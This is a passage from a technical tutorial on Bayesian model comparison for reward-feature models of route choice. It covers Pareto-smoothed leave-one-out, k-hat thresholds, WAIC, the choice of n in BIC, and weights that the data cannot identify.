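A variance of 0.664 would also trigger a warning. In simulations, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* found p_waic unreliable when the variance for any single observation exceeded 0.4. This cutoff has no theoretical basis, but a variance of 0.664 is suspicious in the running example. Set A has three weights, so the 200 variances should add up to about 3 and average 0.015. This one trip would account for more than a fifth of the penalty.

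This example uses four draws only to show the arithmetic. The fourth draw has 62% of the total weight, and without it the leave-one-out value would be −1.414. Four draws are also far too few for Pareto smoothing, which fits a curve to at most a fifth of the importance weights, or less than one weight here.

### Pareto smoothing

Thousands of draws do not always solve the problem. The importance weights can have infinite variance, and then a single rare draw can make the running estimate jump even late in a long simulation. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, stabilize the estimate by fitting a smooth curve to the largest weights. For each left-out observation, the procedure runs as follows:

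1. Take the M largest importance weights, where M = min(S/5, 3√S). With 4,000 draws, M is about 190.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard model for values above a cutoff u, with a scale σ and a shape that controls how heavy the tail is. The estimated shape is k-hat, which has nothing to do with the number of parameters k.
3. Replace the z-th smallest of the M weights with the value that the fitted curve puts at probability q = (z − ½)/M, which is u + (σ/k-hat) × [(1 − q)^(−k-hat) − 1].
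4. Lower any smoothed weight that exceeds the largest original weight to that value.

Writing wᵢₛ for the resulting weights, the score is

elpd_psis-loo = Σᵢ log[Σₛ wᵢₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) / Σₛ wᵢₛ]

Smoothing adds a little bias but makes the estimate much steadier. How much it can help depends on k-hat, the estimate of the tail's shape parameter. With 190 weights in the tail, the largest smoothed weight is about 11 scale units above the cutoff when k-hat is 0.2, 37 when it is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.7. The raw weights have a finite variance only if the shape parameter is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if it is below 1.

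### The k-hat threshold

Until 2024 the usual advice was to treat k-hat below 0.5 as good and values up to 0.7 as acceptable, whatever the number of draws. The current rule accepts an estimate when

k-hat < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

The rule comes from a longer version of the smoothing method that Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published under the same title. According to Stan's *loo 2.10.1* (2026), the release notes for the R package that computes both scores, the first part of the rule gives 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.6 for 320, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,200. By the same formula, a k-hat of 0.8 would need 100,000 draws, and 0.9 would need ten billion. The rule is capped at 0.7 because bias dominates the error above that value, however many draws there are.

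The package calculates the threshold from the number of saved draws, but successive MCMC draws are correlated and carry less information than independent ones. Stan's *loo glossary* warns that this makes the threshold too lenient when the effective number of draws is below 2,200, though the difference is usually negligible if the effective number is more than half the nominal one. Early Bayesian IRL samplers proposed random jumps, which tend to produce either many rejections or highly correlated draws. If 4,000 draws from such a chain carry as much information as 320 independent ones, the threshold should be 0.6.

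A high k-hat identifies an influential observation. In the route data, this observation might be a trip on a steep back road by someone whose other trips all avoid hills, so that removing it would noticeably change the weight on gradient. Very high values often indicate outliers, data processing mistakes or a badly wrong model, so researchers should look at the flagged trips before trying to repair the score.

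Ignoring the flags can distort a comparison of feature sets. If the rare draws with huge importance weights are missing from the sample, the harmonic mean is too high, so PSIS-LOO tends to overstate how well the model predicts. Vehtari and Bockting measured this error on up to 37 combinations of models and datasets, many chosen to be difficult, running each method 100 times. For one model of cockroach counts, PSIS-LOO was 249 units of log-likelihood too high, while the error predicted from a single run was about 10. A large feature set, or one with separate weights for each person, is more likely to have influential observations, and its score may be inflated for that reason alone.

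Since June 2026, the package's model comparison table has included a column that counts the observations above the threshold for each model. The total score can be inexact even when no observation is flagged. The package also reports a simulation error for the total, but it treats the errors of different observations as independent even though they all come from the same draws. In Vehtari and Bockting's tests, this assumption could make the reported error little more than half its true size. They propose trusting a PSIS-LOO score only when every k-hat is at most 0.7 and a corrected estimate of the total error is below 1 unit. Both conditions matter. In six of their test cases, the estimated error was below 1 unit but the real error was between 1.1 and 3.4, and only k-hat revealed the problem.

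### What to do when k-hat is too high

Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy, and below 2,200 draws it also raises the threshold. Beyond that, it rarely helps much.

Moment matching tries to make the existing draws better represent the posterior without observation i. It uses the importance weights to estimate that posterior's mean, then shifts all the draws so that their mean matches the estimate. If that is not enough, it also adjusts their variances and covariances. It then recomputes the importance weights and k-hat. In a planning model, this requires extra computation because each shifted draw is a new list of reward weights and needs a new planning solution.

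For a Poisson model of the cockroach counts, moment matching cut the error from 21 units to 1.0, but on another dataset it increased the error from 2.2 to 3.7. Vehtari and Bockting therefore recommend it only as a check. If fewer than 8% of the observations have Pareto k values above 0.7 and moment matching brings all of those values below 0.7, they keep the original PSIS-LOO estimate. In some runs that passed this check, the estimate was still wrong by up to 2.6 units, which is most of Set B's 3.5-unit lead over Set A.

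Mixture sampling changes the distribution that the draws come from. It runs the sampler once more, on

q(θ) ∝ p(θ | y) Σⱼ 1/p(yⱼ | θ)

which is a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. The importance weight of a draw for observation i is then that observation's share of the sum, so it can never exceed one. In a planning model, one solution per θ supplies every term in the sum, and the extra run should cost about as much as the original fit. The mixture works badly when a few hard-to-predict observations dominate it. Vehtari and Bockting balance it by multiplying each term by the PSIS-LOO estimate of that observation's predictive probability. Balancing reduced the error in 27 of 36 cases. Where the observations were already similar, it added some simulation noise, which more draws removed.

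If only a few observations are above the threshold, one can refit the model without each of them in turn. If there are many, K-fold cross-validation takes less computation. It divides the data into K groups, usually ten, and predicts each group from a model fitted to the others. With ten groups and 200 choices, each model is fitted to only 180, so the score slightly understates how well a model fitted to all 200 would predict. All feature sets should use the same groups.

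Refitting can also fail, though researchers usually treat it as exact. A refit estimates the probability of the left-out observation by averaging over new draws. If the observation is very unlikely under most draws and fairly likely under a few, the average depends on whether the sample includes those few. In one of Vehtari and Bockting's tests, a model too narrow for its data got a refitting score 78 units too low. They recommend the CV bridge, which combines the draws from each refit with draws from the fit to the full data and needs no further sampling.

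Sometimes it is better to change the model. With the Poisson model of the cockroach counts, PSIS-LOO, mixture sampling and refitting all failed, but with a negative binomial model, which allows more variation, every method came within about 1 unit. A route-choice model can be changed similarly by assuming that people choose at random on a small share of trips. If that share is 2% and there are four routes, every route has a probability of at least 0.005, and no importance weight can exceed 200. This assumption changes the choice rule, so every candidate feature set has to use the new rule.

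### When each person has their own weights

When a model gives each person separate reward weights, PSIS-LOO can fail for people with only one observation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies PSIS-LOO with moment matching to 29,923 observations and reports 21 with k-hat above 0.7, of which 19 were the only observation in their group. Removing such an observation leaves only the prior to determine that group's parameter, so the posterior distributions with and without it are far apart.

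Leaving out many choices at once makes the mismatch worse. In an example from closely related choice models, *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* used PSIS-LOO to compare eight models of how people choose among options with uncertain payoffs. Each left-out unit contained all of one participant's choices under one drug condition. The importance weight for such a unit is the reciprocal of a product of many probabilities, so small differences between draws multiply.

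The usual remedy is to average over the person's own weights before computing the importance weights. *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (2026) explains that this helps because it removes from the reweighting exactly the parameters that the left-out data had tightly constrained. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, compared 11 ways of scoring whole groups and found that this averaging made importance sampling much more reliable. A normal approximation to the average was often efficient but sometimes disagreed with their reference. The method is far easier to apply to listed routes than to a planning model, which needs a separate planning solution for every set of personal weights in the average.

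### Reading p_loo

The leave-one-out counterpart of p_waic is p_loo, the fit to the observed data, averaged over the posterior, minus elpd_psis-loo. For the trip with four draws, it is −1.609 + 2.090, or about 0.48. Its sum over all choices estimates the effective number of parameters. In a well-behaved model, this sum is below both the actual number of parameters and the number of observations.

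If Set A, which has three reward weights, had a p_loo of 12, the model would fit some choices far better than it could predict them when they were left out. A missing feature, such as tolls, could cause this, and so could two groups of drivers with opposite preferences. Under Stan's guidance, a p_loo above the number of parameters is a possible sign of severe misspecification. When there are few parameters and many observations, simulating choices from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones usually reveals the problem. A modest excess, such as the p_loo of 1.28 for one feature, may only mean that the softmax rule fits imperfectly.

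When some k-hat values exceed 0.7 and p_loo is far below the number of parameters, the likely cause is again misspecification. If p_loo is only somewhat below that number and the model has more than about one parameter for every five observations, the model may be too flexible for the data, or its prior too weak. Giving each of the 20 people three weights of their own would make 60 parameters for 200 choices, above the limit of about 40. High k-hat values also tend to make elpd_psis-loo too high and therefore p_loo too low, so any excess of p_loo over the number of parameters may be larger than it looks.

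### Choosing between WAIC and LOO

WAIC and exact leave-one-out converge as the number of observations grows, provided the observations are independent given the parameters. With more observations, each one has less influence on the posterior, its log-likelihood varies less from draw to draw, and the terms on which the two scores differ become negligible. Magnusson and colleagues note that this holds even for singular models such as neural networks. But more data helps only if it reduces uncertainty about the parameters. Adding new drivers with ten trips each does little to reduce uncertainty about the existing drivers' personal weights.

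In finite samples, WAIC can differ greatly from exact leave-one-out without its variance reaching the warning level of 0.4. Suppose that 3,960 of 4,000 draws give a chosen route a probability of 0.30 and the other 40 give it 0.002. The variance of the log probability is then only 0.25, and WAIC's contribution is −1.46. The log of the harmonic mean of the probabilities is −2.12. If the draws represent the posterior accurately, this is the exact leave-one-out value, and WAIC's contribution is too high by 0.65. The variance understates the effect of the 1% of draws that make the route nearly impossible.

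This is why most recent guidance prefers PSIS-LOO. The July 2026 version of the package's help page for its WAIC function, *Widely applicable information criterion (WAIC)*, recommends PSIS-LOO because it comes with useful diagnostics and estimates of simulation error. Both scores use the same table, so WAIC saves no planning. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, which is about reconstructing evolutionary trees, also prefers leave-one-out but describes WAIC as a good complement for large datasets, where it is easy to compute. For reward models, a large difference between the two scores is a good reason to look at individual observations.

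### Does it matter that LOO never settles on the simpler model?

Like AIC, leave-one-out is not consistent. If a smaller model is true, more data does not make the preference for it grow without limit. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) argue in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that this makes it unsuitable for testing scientific claims. Their first example compares a general law, under which an event always happens, with a rival model that allows the event any probability between 0 and 1. Every observation confirms the law, but its advantage in leave-one-out score approaches a limit that depends on the rival's prior. With a uniform prior, the limit is 1 unit. Exponentiating the scores to get model weights then gives the law a weight of about 0.73 after infinitely many confirmations. With Jeffreys's prior, another common choice, each new confirmation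 lowers the law's advantage, from 0.69 after one observation toward 0.5.

Their second example also applies to reward features. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two routes that differ only in gradient and takes each exactly half the time. One model fixes the weight on gradient at zero, giving each route a probability of one half. The other allows any probability, with a uniform prior. After n choices, the zero-weight model's leave-one-out log score is higher by n log((n + 1)/n), which approaches 1 as n grows. The evidence, which BIC approximates, increasingly favors the zero-weight model, by about 11 to 1 after 200 choices and 113 to 1 after 20,000.

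Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that the limit is a known property and does little harm. The models are nested, and as data accumulate, the larger model's estimate of the probability approaches one half. The two models then make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one is reported. They also object to turning scores directly into weights, since this ignores the uncertainty in the difference between the scores. They prefer stacking, which chooses the mixture of models with the best leave-one-out predictions. In the example of the general law, stacking gives the law all the weight at any sample size.

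Like many people who prefer AIC, Vehtari and colleagues think that almost no candidate model is ever true. They would usually keep the larger model if it passes its checks, to avoid understating uncertainty. They see a more serious limitation in the opposite case, where the larger model is right but only slightly better. Suppose the driver takes the flatter route 51% of the time. It takes about 2,500 choices to estimate that probability to within one percentage point. Over those choices, the true advantage of including gradient totals about half a unit, which is roughly how much estimating the extra weight lowers the score. Leave-one-out needs far more data to identify the larger model with confidence.

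Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reply that psychologists want to understand behavior, and that prediction is only a means to that end. They also argue that Bayesian model comparison does not require any candidate to be true, because it measures only the candidates' relative plausibility. If one divides a parameter's possible values into three ranges and treats each range as a model, Bayesian averaging over the three gives the same answer as estimating the parameter directly. Methods based on leave-one-out lack this property, so their answer can depend on what one chooses to call a model.

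Vehtari and colleagues have the better argument when the reward model is meant to predict choices, because a useless feature ends up with a weight near zero and does little harm to the predictions. Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that a leave-one-out score cannot provide strong evidence that drivers ignore gradient. But much of the difficulty comes from testing whether the weight is exactly zero, and few people studying drivers need to know that. The *Rejoinder* describes a commentary by Shiffrin and Chandramouli showing that the inconsistency disappears if the competing models cover ranges that do not overlap. For gradient, one model could restrict the weight to values too small to change any route's probability by more than a percentage point, and the other could cover everything larger.

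## What counts as one observation

In the running example, an observation could be one of the 200 route choices, one of the 20 people, or, in a step-by-step model, one of thousands of turns at junctions. If the log-likelihood stays the same, the unit of observation does not affect AIC, because its formula does not include n, the number of observations. It does affect BIC, which includes n, and WAIC and PSIS-LOO, which add up one term per observation, because it determines which data go into each term.

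### The n in BIC

BIC's log n reflects how fast the peak of the log-likelihood narrows as independent, identically distributed observations accumulate. Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi (2014) point out in *The Effective Sample Size* that sample size is not well defined in other settings. One then has to work out how fast the information about each parameter grows, where information is the curvature of the whole log-likelihood in that parameter's direction.

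Different parameters can have different sample sizes. *Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the example of several groups with r measurements each. Each group's mean has a sample size of r, however many groups there are.

A different problem is whether to count trips or steps. Suppose each of the 200 trips passes 30 junctions, for 6,000 steps in total. With deterministic dynamics, the log-likelihood is the same either way. But BIC requires each added feature to raise the log-likelihood by 2.65 if n is the number of trips, and by 4.35 if n is the number of steps. Large-sample theory doesn't settle the choice, because if trips keep the same length while their number grows, the two penalties differ by a constant, and BIC ignores constants anyway. Counting steps has a practical defect, though, because n then depends on how the map divides roads. Splitting every road segment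 in two would double the number of steps without recording any more behavior.

People matter more than steps when their weights differ. Suppose the weight on travel time has variance τ² across people, and a single choice measures one person's weight with error variance v. If J people make m choices each, the information about the average weight is roughly

J / (τ² + v/m)

More choices per person reduce only v/m, so the information cannot exceed J/τ². If v is ten times τ², doubling the choices per person from 10 to 20 increases the information by a third, while doubling the number of people doubles it.

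Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, work this out for linear models of clustered data, such as students within schools. In place of k log n, their penalty is

K₁ log N + K₂ log J

where N is the number of observations and J the number of clusters. K₁ counts the residual variance and the weights that are the same in every cluster, provided their features vary within clusters. K₂ counts the averages of weights that differ between clusters, the weights on traits of the cluster itself, and the variances and covariances of the differing weights. For the route data, if people differ in how much they mind hills, the average weight on gradient gets log 20. So does a weight on age times gradient. A weight on traffic signals that everyone shares gets log 200.

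Softmax choice models are not linear, but Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), in *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, had already derived a BIC that depends on which parameters vary between people. *BIC selection procedures in mixed effects models* covers nonlinear models and explains the result by how precisely each kind of parameter can be estimated. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of people for parameters that describe varying weights, and with the square root of the total number of observations for shared parameters. Lorah and Womack (2019), in *Value of sample size for computation of the Bayesian information criterion*, tested several choices of n on simulated data. As Cho and colleagues summarize the results, BIC behaved well when n was the number of clusters for cluster-level features and the total number of observations for the rest.

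In *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data*, Jones instead replaces n with one effective sample size for the whole dataset, calculated from the correlations between responses. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) gives two special cases. If any two responses by the same person have correlation ρ, then m responses count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.2, ten responses count as 3.6, and all those from the 20 people count as about 71. If the correlation instead weakens with distance along a sequence, starting at φ between neighboring steps, m steps count as 1 + (m − 1)(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.5, a 30-step trip counts as about 11 steps. Both formulas assume a continuous response, so they are only a rough guide for route choices.

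Software packages also differ in which n they use. Cho and colleagues found that SPSS, Mplus and the R package lme4 use the total number of observations, while the MIXED procedure in SAS uses the number of clusters in a simple two-level model. Textbooks differ in the same way.

### The running example at n = 20

For the running example, the choice of n decides which feature set has the lower BIC:

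| Value of n | What it counts | BIC, Set A | BIC, Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | People | 429.0 | 425.0 |
| 71 | Effective responses, if ρ = 0.2 | 432.8 | 432.6 |
| 200 | Choices | 435.9 | 438.8 |
| 6,000 | Steps, at 30 per trip | 446.1 | 459.2 |

Set B has the lower BIC whenever n is below about 76. By Jones's formula, that happens when the correlation within people is above 0.18.

Setting n to the number of people, 20, is safe only with a likelihood that accounts for the dependence among each person's choices. Without one, B's lower BIC at n = 20 does not show that B is the better set. Lowering n reduces BIC's penalty for extra features, even though dependent data contain less information than they seem to. Suppose each person made only one real choice and a logging error recorded it ten times. The true log-likelihoods would then be a tenth of the reported ones, −21.0 for A and −20.35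 for B. With n = 20, BIC would be 51.0 for A and 58.7 for B, clearly favoring A. Changing n to 20 but keeping the inflated log-likelihoods would instead put B ahead by 4.0.

Using n = 200 is defensible if everyone shares the same weights and the choices are independent given those weights. Using n = 20 is defensible if the weights vary from person to person, the model includes that variation, and the question is about the average weights. But adding three features to such a model adds three averages and three variances, so even at n = 20 the log-likelihood must rise by 9.0 units. If the model also allows correlations among all the weights, the three features add 18 parameters and the log-likelihood must rise by 27 units. The researcher therefore has to refit both feature sets with varying weights, and the BICs of 429.0 and 425.0 don't apply to the new fits. With only ten noisy choices per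 person, the right penalty for an average weight may also lie between log 20 and log 200, since v/m is still large compared with τ².

One other argument for n = 20 applies even if everyone shares the same weights. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* cautions that an effective sample size results from the choice of prior and is not intrinsic to the problem. Using n = 200 corresponds roughly to a prior that carries as much information as one choice, and using n = 20 to a prior that carries as much as one person's ten choices. With the ten-choice prior and the same assumptions as before, the log evidence favors B by about 1.6. A researcher who has that much prior knowledge can use n = 20 but should give this as the reason.

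### The left-out unit sets the prediction task

For WAIC and PSIS-LOO, the choice of unit is part of the question that the score answers:

| Unit left out | What the model has still seen | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The rest of the trip | Another decision on the same trip |
| One trip | The person's other trips | Another trip by a known person |
| One person | Only other people | The trips of a new person |

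A navigation company that wants to improve predictions for its existing users needs the trip-level score, whereas a city planning a road for drivers it has never observed needs the person-level score.

Psychologists use several of these units, though mostly to compare models of learning and choice rather than reward features. Mikus, Korb and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, left out single trials when comparing three models of how 112 people chose between spaceships that earned them points. Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions*, had 178 people choose cards in four blocks of 50 trials. They left out one block at a time, refitted each model to the other three, and predicted the choices in the omitted block. Both studies gave each person their own parameters,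 so both scores estimate how well a model predicts more behavior by the people it was fitted to.

Single trials are a questionable unit when people learn across trials. In the winning model from the comparison by Mikus and colleagues, an option's value depends on the last outcome it produced. The result of a left-out trial therefore still affects the model's predictions for later trials, which help to fit the parameters. In a step-by-step reward model, the next recorded state similarly reveals which action the person took. This does no direct harm, because the model predicts each action from the current state alone. But the rest of the trip may reflect circumstances that the features omit, such as rain or a late start, and the weights partly adapt to them. A step-level score then gives little information about trips on other days.

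The choice of observation also matters in K-fold cross-validation. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* recommends usually assigning observations to groups at random. If each observation is a single choice, most people will have choices in several groups, and the score will measure predictions for people whose other choices helped fit the model. Scoring predictions for new people requires putting all of each person's choices in the same group.

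### Known people and new people

When each person has their own weights, there are two different likelihoods. The conditional likelihood, p(yⱼᵢ | θⱼ), is the probability of person j's i-th choice given that person's weights. The marginal likelihood averages over the weights the person might have. With μ and Ω for the mean and covariance of the weights across people,

p(yⱼ | μ, Ω) = ∫ [Πᵢ p(yⱼᵢ | θⱼ)] p(θⱼ | μ, Ω) dθⱼ

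In *An iterative algorithm for joint covariate and random effect selection*, Delattre and Poursat (2016) use the marginal form in their BIC and note that the integral often has no closed form and needs approximation.

Suppose half of all drivers take the flatter of two routes 90% of the time, and the other half take it 10% of the time. Ten flat choices in a row have a log probability of 10 log 0.9, or −1.05, for someone known to prefer flat routes, and log[½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰)], or −1.75, for a new person. The difference, log 2, comes from not knowing which kind of driver the new person is. Averaging over the two kinds of driver separately for each choice would give 10 log 0.5, or −6.93, which is wrong for the whole sequence because the first few choices reveal a lot about the rest.

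The example also shows that a feature's apparent value can depend on the prediction task. Gradient is very useful for predicting known drivers' choices and a new driver's whole sequence of choices, but it doesn't help predict a new driver's first choice, because the probability is one half with or without it.

Vaida and Blanchard (2005), in *Conditional Akaike information for mixed-effects models*, make the same distinction for AIC. They show that the usual AIC, based on the marginal likelihood, is not appropriate for questions about the particular clusters in the data. Their conditional AIC uses an effective number of parameters, which lies between the count for a model in which clusters don't differ and the count for one with separate parameters for every cluster. If the weights in Set A vary independently and v is again ten times τ² for each, ten choices determine each of a person's weights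 about as precisely as the population distribution does. A person's deviation from the average on each weight then counts as about half a parameter, and the conditional count is about 32. The marginal model has six parameters: three averages and three variances.

Leaving out a whole person often breaks importance sampling, because only that person's choices pin down their weights. If the likelihood and the population distribution are both roughly normal and there is one weight, the tail shape that k-hat estimates works out to

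τ² / (τ² + v/m)

When v is ten times τ², this is 0.5 for ten choices and rises above 0.7 at 24 choices, so more data about each person makes the problem worse.

The usual remedy is to integrate out the person's weights. For each posterior draw of μ and Ω, the researcher samples perhaps 1,000 new lists of weights from the population distribution. For each list, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the person's choices, then averages these products across lists and uses the reciprocal of the average as the importance weight.

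Refitting avoids importance sampling. The researcher removes one person, fits the model to the other 19, draws new weights from the fitted population distribution, and averages the joint probability of the removed person's choices over those draws. This takes 20 fits per feature set, or fewer if several people are removed at once. It may still be the simpler method for a planning model, because integration requires solving the planning problem so many times.

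### Dependence and standard errors

Choices can be dependent even in a model that gives everyone the same weights. If some people dislike hills more than others and the model ignores this, it will be wrong in the same direction on many of a person's trips. Suppose the gradients of the log-probabilities for any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their sum over ten choices is then 1.9 times what it would be under independence. Computing WAIC with each person as one observation then raises p_waic from about 3 to 5.7 for Set A and from 6 to 11.4 for Set B. A higher average likelihood offsets half of each increase, so B's lead in elpd falls from 3.5 to a little over 2. Both figures are valid, the larger for predicting more choices by these 20 people and the smaller for predicting choices by new people.

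Standard errors are more fragile because the usual formula for a difference in elpd, √n times the standard deviation of the per-observation differences, assumes that those differences are independent. If each person contributes m differences with pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 1.7 times the reported one.

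When each person contributes many trials, even tiny correlations matter. Ben-Artzi and colleagues calculated standard errors over 34,096 trials, about 192 per person. Their best model led the next by 35.2 units with a standard error of 16.1, just over the two standard errors they required. A correlation of about 0.001 between the differences for a person's trials would bring that lead below the threshold. Their lead over the simplest model, 114.8 units with a standard error of 19.4, would stay above it up to a correlation of about 0.04.

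The remedy is to add up the differences within each person, then calculate the standard error from those totals. In the running example this leaves only 20 totals, so the standard error is itself rather uncertain, but one person's habits no longer count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### A test on random walks

Detecting dependence between steps can also be the researcher's goal. Chang (2017), in *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains*, simulated random walks among eight states to see which criteria recover the right memory length, the number of earlier states that affect the next one. These models have no rewards, but they show how the criteria behave on sequences when the true memory length is known. For each true memory length from zero to five, Chang drew one random set of transition probabilities and generated 10,000 datasets. WAIC and leave-one-out treated whole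 trajectories as units, while BIC counted every transition. Leave-one-out has an exact formula here, so the simulations did not test Pareto smoothing.

Leave-one-out performed slightly better than the variance-based WAIC. AIC did well when the true memory was short but needed more data than either to detect a longer one, and BIC needed the most data. With 64 trajectories and a true memory of two steps, no criterion selected a one-step memory.

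BIC favors simpler models partly because its n counts every transition. A model with a memory of two steps has a separate set of probabilities for each of 64 possible histories, and only the transitions that follow a given history inform its set. If a dataset had 512 transitions spread evenly over the histories, each set would have a sample size of eight. BIC's penalty would be ½ log 512, or 3.1 units, per parameter, but ½ log 8, or 1.0, would better match the amount of data that informs each parameter.

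Chang reports that Bayes factors, which compare models by their evidence, increasingly chose too long a memory as data accumulated. This is hard to accept, because the simulation drew its true probabilities from the same distribution that the analysis used as a prior, and the evidence should then favor the true model on average. An earlier letter on the same simulation, Chang (2017), *Determination of hysteresis in finite-state random walks using Bayesian cross validation*, averaged the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior, which uses the data twice and favors complexity. The later paper gives the correct formula, so the cause is unclear, but the result is weak evidence against Bayes factors or BIC.

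Weak dependence is hard to detect with any of these criteria. Chang also simulated basketball free throws with the dependence estimated from LeBron James's 2016–2017 season, using 91 games of about 7.6 shots each. The criteria chose the true one-step memory slightly less than half the time. On the real shots, a model in which only a miss affects the next shot had an AIC of 869.4, compared with about 871 for complete independence, and also did better than the full one-step model. A route model can likewise represent dependence with a single feature for staying on the current road.

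## Features whose weights the data cannot determine

The AIC and BIC comparisons so far have counted one parameter for each feature. That count is too high if some weight, or combination of weights, can change without changing any predicted probability. Researchers can find such weights before fitting by checking how the features vary among the options each person had.

### Counting weights with the feature covariance

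Take the maximum-entropy model with deterministic dynamics. The log-likelihood of trip i is θ·f(τᵢ) − log Zᵢ(θ), where Zᵢ sums over the feasible paths from that trip's start to its goal. The first term is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from log Zᵢ. The gradient of log Zᵢ is the model's expected feature totals, E[f], and its matrix of second derivatives is

E[f fᵀ] − E[f] E[f]ᵀ = Covᵢ(f)

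The negative Hessian of the full log-likelihood is therefore Σᵢ Covᵢ(f), the covariance of the feature totals under the model, summed over trips. The same formula holds for listed routes, with the covariance taken over each list.

When the weights move in a direction ξ, the curvature is Σᵢ Varᵢ(ξ·f), which is zero only if ξ·f is the same for all the options in each trip. The move then adds the same amount to the reward of every option in a trip, so no probability changes. The number of weights the data can determine is therefore the rank of the summed covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. This rank is the k that belongs in AIC and BIC.

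Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the directions without curvature are the same at every θ, because the softmax model gives every feasible path some probability at any weights. The researcher can therefore compute the rank at θ = 0. For the 200 route choices, the researcher subtracts each list's average feature values from its four routes, stacks the resulting 800 rows and finds the rank of that table. The researcher has to subtract list by list because a feature that differs only between trips, like prompt length in a preference model, varies in the pooled data but has no effect.

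When transitions are random, some of the variation in feature totals is due to luck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general formula for the matrix counts only the variation due to actions. For each action, it takes the expected future total of a feature after that action and subtracts the average of that total over all the actions the model might take in that state. Breakdowns that delay every route equally make travel time vary, but they add nothing to the matrix.

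The log-likelihood may also have several peaks when transitions are random. In a two-step example from the same paper, the negative log-likelihood of a single trajectory is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between. An optimizer can stop at the wrong peak, so AIC and BIC need fits from several starting points. Matching feature totals avoids this problem, but with random transitions it no longer gives the maximum-likelihood weights in a finite sample.

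### Progress toward the goal

Suppose a researcher adds the number of traffic signals and progress toward the goal to Set A, which contains travel time, distance and turns. Progress on each step is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal. If a route passes junctions that lie 4, 3, 3.5, 1 and 0 km from the goal, its progress is 1, −0.5, 2.5 and 1, which adds up to 4. Progress also adds up to 4 on any other route between the same two points. A weight w on progress therefore multiplies the exponentiated reward of every route by exp(4w), and Z by the same factor, so w cancels out of the route probabilities.

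The covariance matrix has a row and a column of zeros for progress, so its rank is at most four. If the other four features vary independently, the data can determine four of this reward's five weights. AIC's penalty should then be 8 instead of 10, and BIC's at n = 200 should be 21.2 instead of 26.5. Counting the progress weight can change which feature set scores better. If signals improve the log-likelihood by 1.5, adding signals and progress together lowers AIC by 1 when only the signals weight is counted, but raises it by 1 when both are.

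Adding the progress feature leaves the evidence unchanged because its weight does not affect the likelihood. WAIC and PSIS-LOO do not use k. If the progress weight has its own proper prior (one that integrates to one), its posterior equals that prior, and both scores match those of the four-feature model up to simulation error. With a flat prior, the sampled values of this weight would drift indefinitely. The simplest remedy for all four scores is to delete the feature.

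Progress is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Here it is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 1. The weight on progress affects the model's predictions if the model discounts future rewards but the progress feature leaves out γ. The potentials then no longer cancel exactly, and discounted total progress depends on how early a route gets close to the goal. The weight also affects predictions if recordings stop after a fixed time, wherever the driver is, because total progress then varies.

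Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large the ambiguity becomes when the reward can differ freely for every state and action. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 reward values. The four choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so even perfect knowledge of behavior gives only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. When the reward is linear in its features, behavior fails to determine a weight only if some combination of those features has the shaping form.

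Redundant combinations are easy to create by accident. The 22 taxi-route features of Ziebart and colleagues include mileage by road type, by speed and by number of lanes. If every road segment belongs to exactly one category of each kind, each of the three groups adds up to the length of the route. Raising every road-type weight by 1 and lowering every speed weight, or every lane weight, by 1 then does not change the predictions, so the data can determine at most 20 of the 22 weights. With roughly 1,850 training trips, counting the two surplus weights would add 15 to BIC. Dropping one speed category and one lane category removes the redundancy without changing the predictions, but each remaining weight in those groups then measures a difference from the dropped category.

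### Scale, constants and missing variation

A separate rationality parameter β, which multiplies the reward before the softmax, does not add to the parameter count, because choices determine only the ratio of the weights to the noise scale. Set A with a free β still has three countable parameters, and counting four would add 2 to AIC and 5.3 to BIC. This mistake cancels if every candidate has a free β but distorts the comparison if only one does. WAIC and PSIS-LOO depend only on the products of β and the weights. However, separate priors on β and the weights imply a prior on the products that the researcher may not have intended, and the sampler has to explore a long curved ridge, so it is better to fix β at 1. The exception is when two groups share the same weights but differ in how noisily they choose, because the ratio of their scales then affects the predictions and counts as one parameter.

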